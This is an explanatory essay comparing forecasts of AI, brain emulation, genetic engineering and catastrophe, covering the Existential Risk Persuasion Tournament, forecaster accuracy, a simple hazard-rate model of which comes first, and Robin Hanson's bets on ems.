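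Expecting life in 2030 to be familiar is also consistent with a one-in-three chance of transformation by 2040. The dates are ten years apart, and a new technology can become highly capable well before it changes how people live. The share of people who expect little change is also different from the probability they give it. If everyone gave little change a 65% chance, all of them would expect it, but they would still give something else a 35% chance.

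In the rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as a person would. The 69 economists still expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050 in that scenario, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. At that rate the economy doubles in 20 years instead of 28. Their 80% range ran from 1% to 7%. Even at 7%, output would take ten years to double, which is well short of a change on the scale of farming or industry.

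The economists pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from disagreement about how fast AI would improve. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. The economists know much more than most people about how past technologies spread, but none of those technologies could do most of the work of getting itself adopted.

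### The persuasion tournament

The largest comparison of catastrophic risks is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology, climate or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so on long-run questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

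The table compares the median forecasts from the tournament's final report with the estimates in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The threshold for catastrophe is still 10%, and extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people survive. In the first three rows, "experts" means specialists in that subject.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100: superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100: experts | Extinction by 2100: superforecasters | Extinction by 2100: experts | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century |
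|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 17% |

Besides his figures for unforeseen risks and climate change, Ord gives 1 in 50 for other human-made risks, 1 in 1,000 for other environmental damage, 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and about the same for all other natural risks combined.

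Ord's figure for nuclear war is so low because it counts only catastrophes that end humanity or permanently destroy its potential, and a war could kill billions of people without doing either. Superforecasters rank nuclear war above AI as a cause of catastrophe but below it as a cause of extinction, so even one group's ranking depends on how severe the outcome is.

For AI, each definition includes some outcomes that the other leaves out. Ord counts a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to machines, which the tournament would count only if many people died. That may partly explain why his 10% is so far above the experts' 3% for extinction.

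Ord really does disagree with the tournament's forecasters about engineered pathogens. His estimate of the chance that they end humanity's prospects is about three times the experts' estimate for extinction. It is also four times the superforecasters' estimate for a catastrophe, even though a catastrophe need only kill a tenth of all people and a pandemic that ended humanity's prospects would almost certainly kill far more. His estimate covers a period only about a quarter longer than theirs.

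Months of discussion, with money at stake, hardly brought the superforecasters and experts closer together. The results also depend on which experts were chosen. About 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. Ord helped to found that movement, so his agreement with the experts about AI is not fully independent support.

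In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its AI panel, which is newer and broader, about a catastrophe of the same size, and the panel gave lower figures.

| AI-related catastrophe | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' median answers. Even assuming rapid progress, they put the risk by 2100 slightly below the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022. AI has since advanced faster than most of those specialists expected, so the lower figure is probably due more to who took part than to reassuring developments. Without either condition, experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

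Experts also expected AI to account for a larger share of catastrophic risk if it progresses rapidly. In that scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. If progress is rapid, they also saw a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, which would be a large shift in power even if growth hardly changed.

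Panels give much higher probabilities when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance each of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But the examples of catastrophic harm included $100 billion in damage, which is less than a thousandth of world output. A disaster that size could ruin a city without interrupting the growth of the world economy.

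### What happened to the short-run forecasts?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
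|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. But the same improvement in language models drove all four results, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

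Forecasters made the opposite mistake with climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster's estimate was 32 times too high, and the median expert's was 60 times too high. But solar power has grown faster than even optimistic forecasts, so these errors do not show that people overestimate clean energy in general.

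In both fields, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the AI results don't prove that specialists forecast better.

Individuals in both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. The questions favoured these rules, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The rules would also have worked well for most of history, but extending the trend in every decade from 1500 would eventually have missed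 the Industrial Revolution.

Later forecasts have again underestimated the speed of AI progress. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert, superforecaster and member of the public all expected the best AI to complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% success by the end of the year. METR measured just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. By late 2026 the best model could finish about half of tasks that take a working week, and METR's curve suggests it may already have passed eight hours.

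In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and reached a similar conclusion. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. He judged company leaders slightly too optimistic, but thought their forecasts would have done well if the advances they promised within six months had been allowed six to 18. These results support a view Todd already held, since he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, although he found that his own numbers were also too low.

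Panels have repeatedly predicted advances in AI's abilities too late, which justifies expecting further advances sooner than they forecast. There is much less reason to adjust their forecasts of growth or catastrophe in the same way. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, while most of those about politics and culture did not. Older technology forecasts were also more accurate about inventions than about their effects.

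### Can a track record settle the long-run questions?

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-run questions and their estimates of any long-run risk. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. Short-run scores can help identify careless forecasters, but so far they give little reason to prefer either Ord's estimates or the superforecasters'.

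Waiting will not help much to show which group is right either. Suppose someone thinks the superforecasters' 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and the experts' 20% are equally likely to be right, and that under each forecast the yearly risk stays constant until a catastrophe happens. The chance of reaching 2030 without one is then 99.0% under the superforecasters' forecast and 97.7% under the experts'. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, confidence in the superforecasters should rise from 50% to only 50.3%. If none happens by 2100, it should reach 53%. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, raising confidence in the experts to 69%.

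Questions about earlier steps can test the two groups much sooner. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one. But it would mainly show that the experts had understood the pace of AI better. It would not settle whether AGI would then kill a tenth of humanity or double the economy every few years.

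AI systems now make such forecasts too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best of them equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is less clear how well they do on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which a group of AI models estimates the risk of catastrophe almost in real time. This makes forecasts much cheaper and lets researchers see quickly how the models' estimates change with the news. But the models' reputation, like that of human forecasters, is based on questions whose answers arrive soon enough to check, and a good record on those has not yet helped anyone decide whose estimates for 2100 to believe.

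## Which candidate would come first, and how do they affect one another?

No panel has ranked the candidates, but anyone willing to give each one a yearly probability can work out which is likely to come first. Suppose every candidate has a constant hazard rate, meaning the chance that it starts to transform civilisation in a given year if nothing else has done so yet. Then

chance that a candidate is first = its hazard rate / sum of all the hazard rates

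In a year when one of the candidates occurs, the probability that it is AI equals AI's share of the total rate. If none occurs, the odds are the same the next year.

The rates in the following example are invented. AI has a rate of 5% a year, an unforeseen technology 1%, emulation and genetic engineering 0.5% each, and a catastrophe 0.3%. They add up to 7.3%, so AI's chance of coming first is 5/7.3, or about 68%. If AI's rate is only 1%, its chance falls to 1/3.3, or about 30%, the same as an unforeseen technology's. Two people can therefore disagree fivefold about AI's rate and only about twofold about its chance of being first. (Climate change has no rate of its own here because it acts gradually. It would mainly raise the rate of catastrophe or slow down research.)

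Constant rates suit earthquakes better than they suit technologies that are not ready. Nobody will run a human emulation next year, and children selected as embryos need time to grow up. The last two columns of the table therefore use a rate of zero for emulation for the first 20 years and for genetic engineering for the first 40, and the original rates after that.

| Chance of coming first | AI at 5% | AI at 1% | AI at 5%, with waits | AI at 1%, with waits |
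|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 30% | 77% | 37% |
| Unforeseen technology | 14% | 30% | 15% | 37% |
| Emulation | 7% | 15% | 2% | 10% |
| Genetic engineering | 7% | 15% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 4% | 9% | 5% | 11% |

A 40-year wait leaves genetic engineering with almost no chance of coming first if AI develops quickly, because another candidate has usually happened by then. If AI develops slowly, genetic engineering still has a 5% chance of coming first.

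The formula also treats the rates as known. Someone who thinks rates of 5% and 1% are equally likely for AI should average the two answers from the constant-rate columns, which gives 49%. Averaging the rates first gives 57%, which is too high. If 20 years passed without a transformation, confidence in the faster rate should fall from 50% to 31%. A forecaster's estimate of AI's rate should therefore decline as years pass without a transformation, even if the true rate never changes.

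The most serious omission is the candidates' effects on one another. Brain research and AI could speed each other up, and a war could delay both.

### Emulation or AI?

Hanson expected emulation to come first mainly because progress in AI seemed so slow. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he describes asking AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their field had moved towards human ability in that time. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, whereas he thought the scanners, computers and cell models needed for emulation might be ready within about a century.

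This was always weak evidence, because researchers had to guess the total amount of work needed to reach a goal nobody had reached. It also depended on each subfield continuing to advance at its old pace, but language models have since sped up several of them at once.

Hanson's deeper argument is that bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes contain so many interlocking details that adapting them usually makes more sense than designing replacements. He thinks the same is true of the human mind, and that the economy has in turn adapted to human minds. He therefore expected machines that copied the mind's details wholesale to have a strong advantage. He also told AI Impacts that intelligence consists largely of many specialised tools, which makes a single decisive discovery unlikely.

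The way language models were built suggests that he was partly right about inheritance but wrong about how it would happen. Developers trained them on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains many of the details of human thought, so nobody had to write those details out by hand or scan a brain. The method misses whatever people never write down, but it was available decades before emulation could be.

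Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the possible routes to minds that greatly exceed human abilities in nearly every field. Besides AI and emulation, he considered genetic selection, implants that connect brains to computers, and better networks of people. He thought genetic selection could produce only fairly weak forms of superintelligence, and he expected little from implants. He was fairly sure that emulation would not succeed within about 15 years, because it needed equipment that nobody had built. He also thought an early breakthrough in AI was unlikely, but he was less sure of this because AI might need only the right idea, which could conceivably come at any time.

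Bostrom also worried that research on emulation would produce brain-like AI before it produced an emulation. Scientists will understand parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole one. If they discovered a learning rule that operates throughout the cortex, for instance, an AI company could use it immediately, without needing to know the wiring of any particular person's brain. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had suggested something similar. Funding emulation so that it arrives before AI could therefore make AI arrive sooner, and the resulting AI might have some of a brain's abilities without any person's values.

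Hanson compared the brain to tangled old software and doubted that studying it would help AI much. The worry that emulation research would speed up AI has also become less pressing, since AI reached its present abilities with almost no help from brain scans. By one 2026 estimate, an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day.

### What Hanson has bet

Hanson has made an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox on which kind of AGI will dominate. They will settle it when non-biological minds of at least human level routinely control more computing power than ordinary people do, counting human brains as computers. If ems, or systems closely derived from them, control most of that power, Fox owes Hanson the value at that point of $3,000 invested in American shares when the bet was made. Otherwise Hanson owes Fox that amount. In doubtful cases, they will ask whether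 the winning systems are closer to a copy of the cell connections in a particular brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals. Today's language models are clearly closer to the algorithms.

Hanson wins his bet with Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, if ems arrive before "de novo" AGI, meaning AGI that engineers build from scratch. Barnett put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. Around September 2024, 71 forecasters collectively gave Hanson a 3% chance. If ems came first but AI soon controlled more computing power, Hanson would beat Barnett but lose his bet with Fox.

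Hanson now sounds less sure of the order. In Info-Tech's interview *Robin Hanson*, he says emulation is "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get". He still sees "a substantial chance" that it will be the first to reach human level, but fears that the era he described will be "put off for longer than I had hoped". He gives only one number, at least a 1% chance of the scenario, which he considers enough to justify a book. By "substantial" he seems to mean more than 3%, but AI has advanced quickly since the Metaculus forecast and nobody has yet emulated a worm, so even 3% looks too high.

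### If AGI comes first

AGI would speed up emulation, but it could not make cells grow faster. According to a 2026 estimate, if AGI arrived tomorrow and superhuman AI then did nearly all the analysis and design, the physical work would still take at least about six months, and more realistically over a year.

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change with experience | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
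| Scan a mouse, emulate it and test the result | 2–4 months | Each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue chemically takes several weeks |

These steps mostly have to happen in order, and their time ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. A mouse emulation tests whether researchers have the right rules for neurons, and nobody should scan a person before that test succeeds. Scanning destroys the brain, so if researchers later found they hadn't recorded an important protein, they would have to start again with someone else.

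Money would speed up some of this work. Scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and doing it in three months would take roughly four times as many. But if a project needed 20 years of thinking and one year of waiting for cells and chemicals, AI that did the thinking a thousand times faster would cut the total from 21 years to one year and a week.

If brain emulation arrived a year after AGI, the importance of that delay would depend on how fast the economy was growing. If AGI caused output to double every month, the economy would be about 4,000 times larger by the time the first emulation was running. If growth stayed near 3% a year, emulation would arrive in much the same world as AGI did.

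Hanson considered the opposite order, with ems arriving first. He supposed that AI was about three centuries from human level, which is 20 economic doublings at 15 years each. If ems arrived halfway, ten doublings would remain. An em economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months instead of 150 years. He argued that the em era would still be worth studying, because ems would think so fast that those ten months would feel like at least ten centuries to them. His calculation assumes that AI progress keeps pace with economic growth.

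### AI, genes and pathogens

AI could speed up the laboratory stages of genetic engineering. If it made reliable laboratory-grown eggs and sperm possible by 2030 instead of 2040, and halved the time each round of selection takes, the first children born after five rounds would turn 30 around 2062 instead of 2073. Nearly all the remaining time is childhood and education.

AI could raise the risk from engineered pathogens well before it causes explosive economic growth. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his paper, that bottlenecks may delay AI's full effect on growth by decades, and he lists cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous weapons among its possible dangers. Explosive growth requires machines to do almost everything, while an attacker may need help with only a few difficult steps. But some of those steps are practical laboratory work, where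 the 2025 trial with beginners found no clear benefit from AI.

The experts surveyed on human-caused epidemics thought the yearly risk could rise fivefold if AI gained certain abilities. They were considering events far smaller than a catastrophe, but the same increase can be applied to catastrophes in the invented race. Raising their rate from 0.3% to 1.5% a year increases the chance that one comes first from 4% to 18%, and lowers AI's chance from 68% to 59%. AI might also reduce the risk by helping people develop vaccines and detect outbreaks. Which effect is larger probably depends on how quickly governments can deploy new defences.

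### Setbacks to research

A disaster too small to end growth could still affect which candidate comes first. If it halved the rate of every technology in the original example but left the risk of another catastrophe at 0.3%, the chance of a catastrophe coming before any of the technologies would rise from 4% to 8%.

No real disaster would affect all technologies equally. AI and emulation both need advanced chips, and a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the best ones. A war there could set AI back by years and leave fertility clinics almost untouched. Disasters can also speed up research on particular problems. The Second World War led the United States to build an atomic bomb in a few years, and during the Covid-19 pandemic companies developed vaccines in less than a year.

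A frightening accident might persuade governments to stop AI development for a time. This would be emulation's best chance of coming first, because it needs time most. But the halt would have to last through years of laboratory work, done without much help from AI. The 2026 estimate of emulation's timing gives a 10% chance that ems would be useful for making AI safer and a 10% chance that politics would then allow a halt, for a combined chance of only 1%.

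### Would the later candidates still matter?

The arrival of AI would not remove the risk of catastrophe. At a constant 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next century is 26%. A much richer world could afford better protection, but it might also have more dangerous weapons.

If ems arrive after AI, they will matter economically only if there is still work for them to do. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson points out that new technologies often don't fully replace old ones. People still walk despite cars and buy paper books despite e-books, because the newer option isn't better for every purpose. He thinks human workers are losing ground to computers largely because their brains run on biological hardware that hardly improves. Ems would run on the same hardware as AI, so they might win back some of the jobs people had lost. Even if ems earned only 10% of world income,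 he thinks his book *The Age of Em* would still describe their world fairly well. He gave an 80% chance that the book would be a useful guide once ems became cheap, but that is not a forecast that ems will come before AI.

But one em would currently need roughly 20,000 chips, which could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so ems would have to be extraordinarily good workers to justify their cost. Hanson's argument works better for jobs where customers want a human mind, or one particular person.

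Emulation could still matter a great deal for other reasons. Some people would want to be copied to go on living, and societies would have to decide what rights the copies had. If machines did most research, using genetic engineering to produce more gifted scientists would add little to growth, but the technology would still matter to parents who cared about their children's health.

The order also affects how many dangerous transitions people have to get through. Bostrom argued that if emulation came first, the world would have to survive the changes it brought and then face superhuman AI. If AI came first and went well, it could help people manage the arrival of emulation. Emulations might help people prepare for AI, but they would also shorten the time available, because an economy of emulations would develop AI faster.
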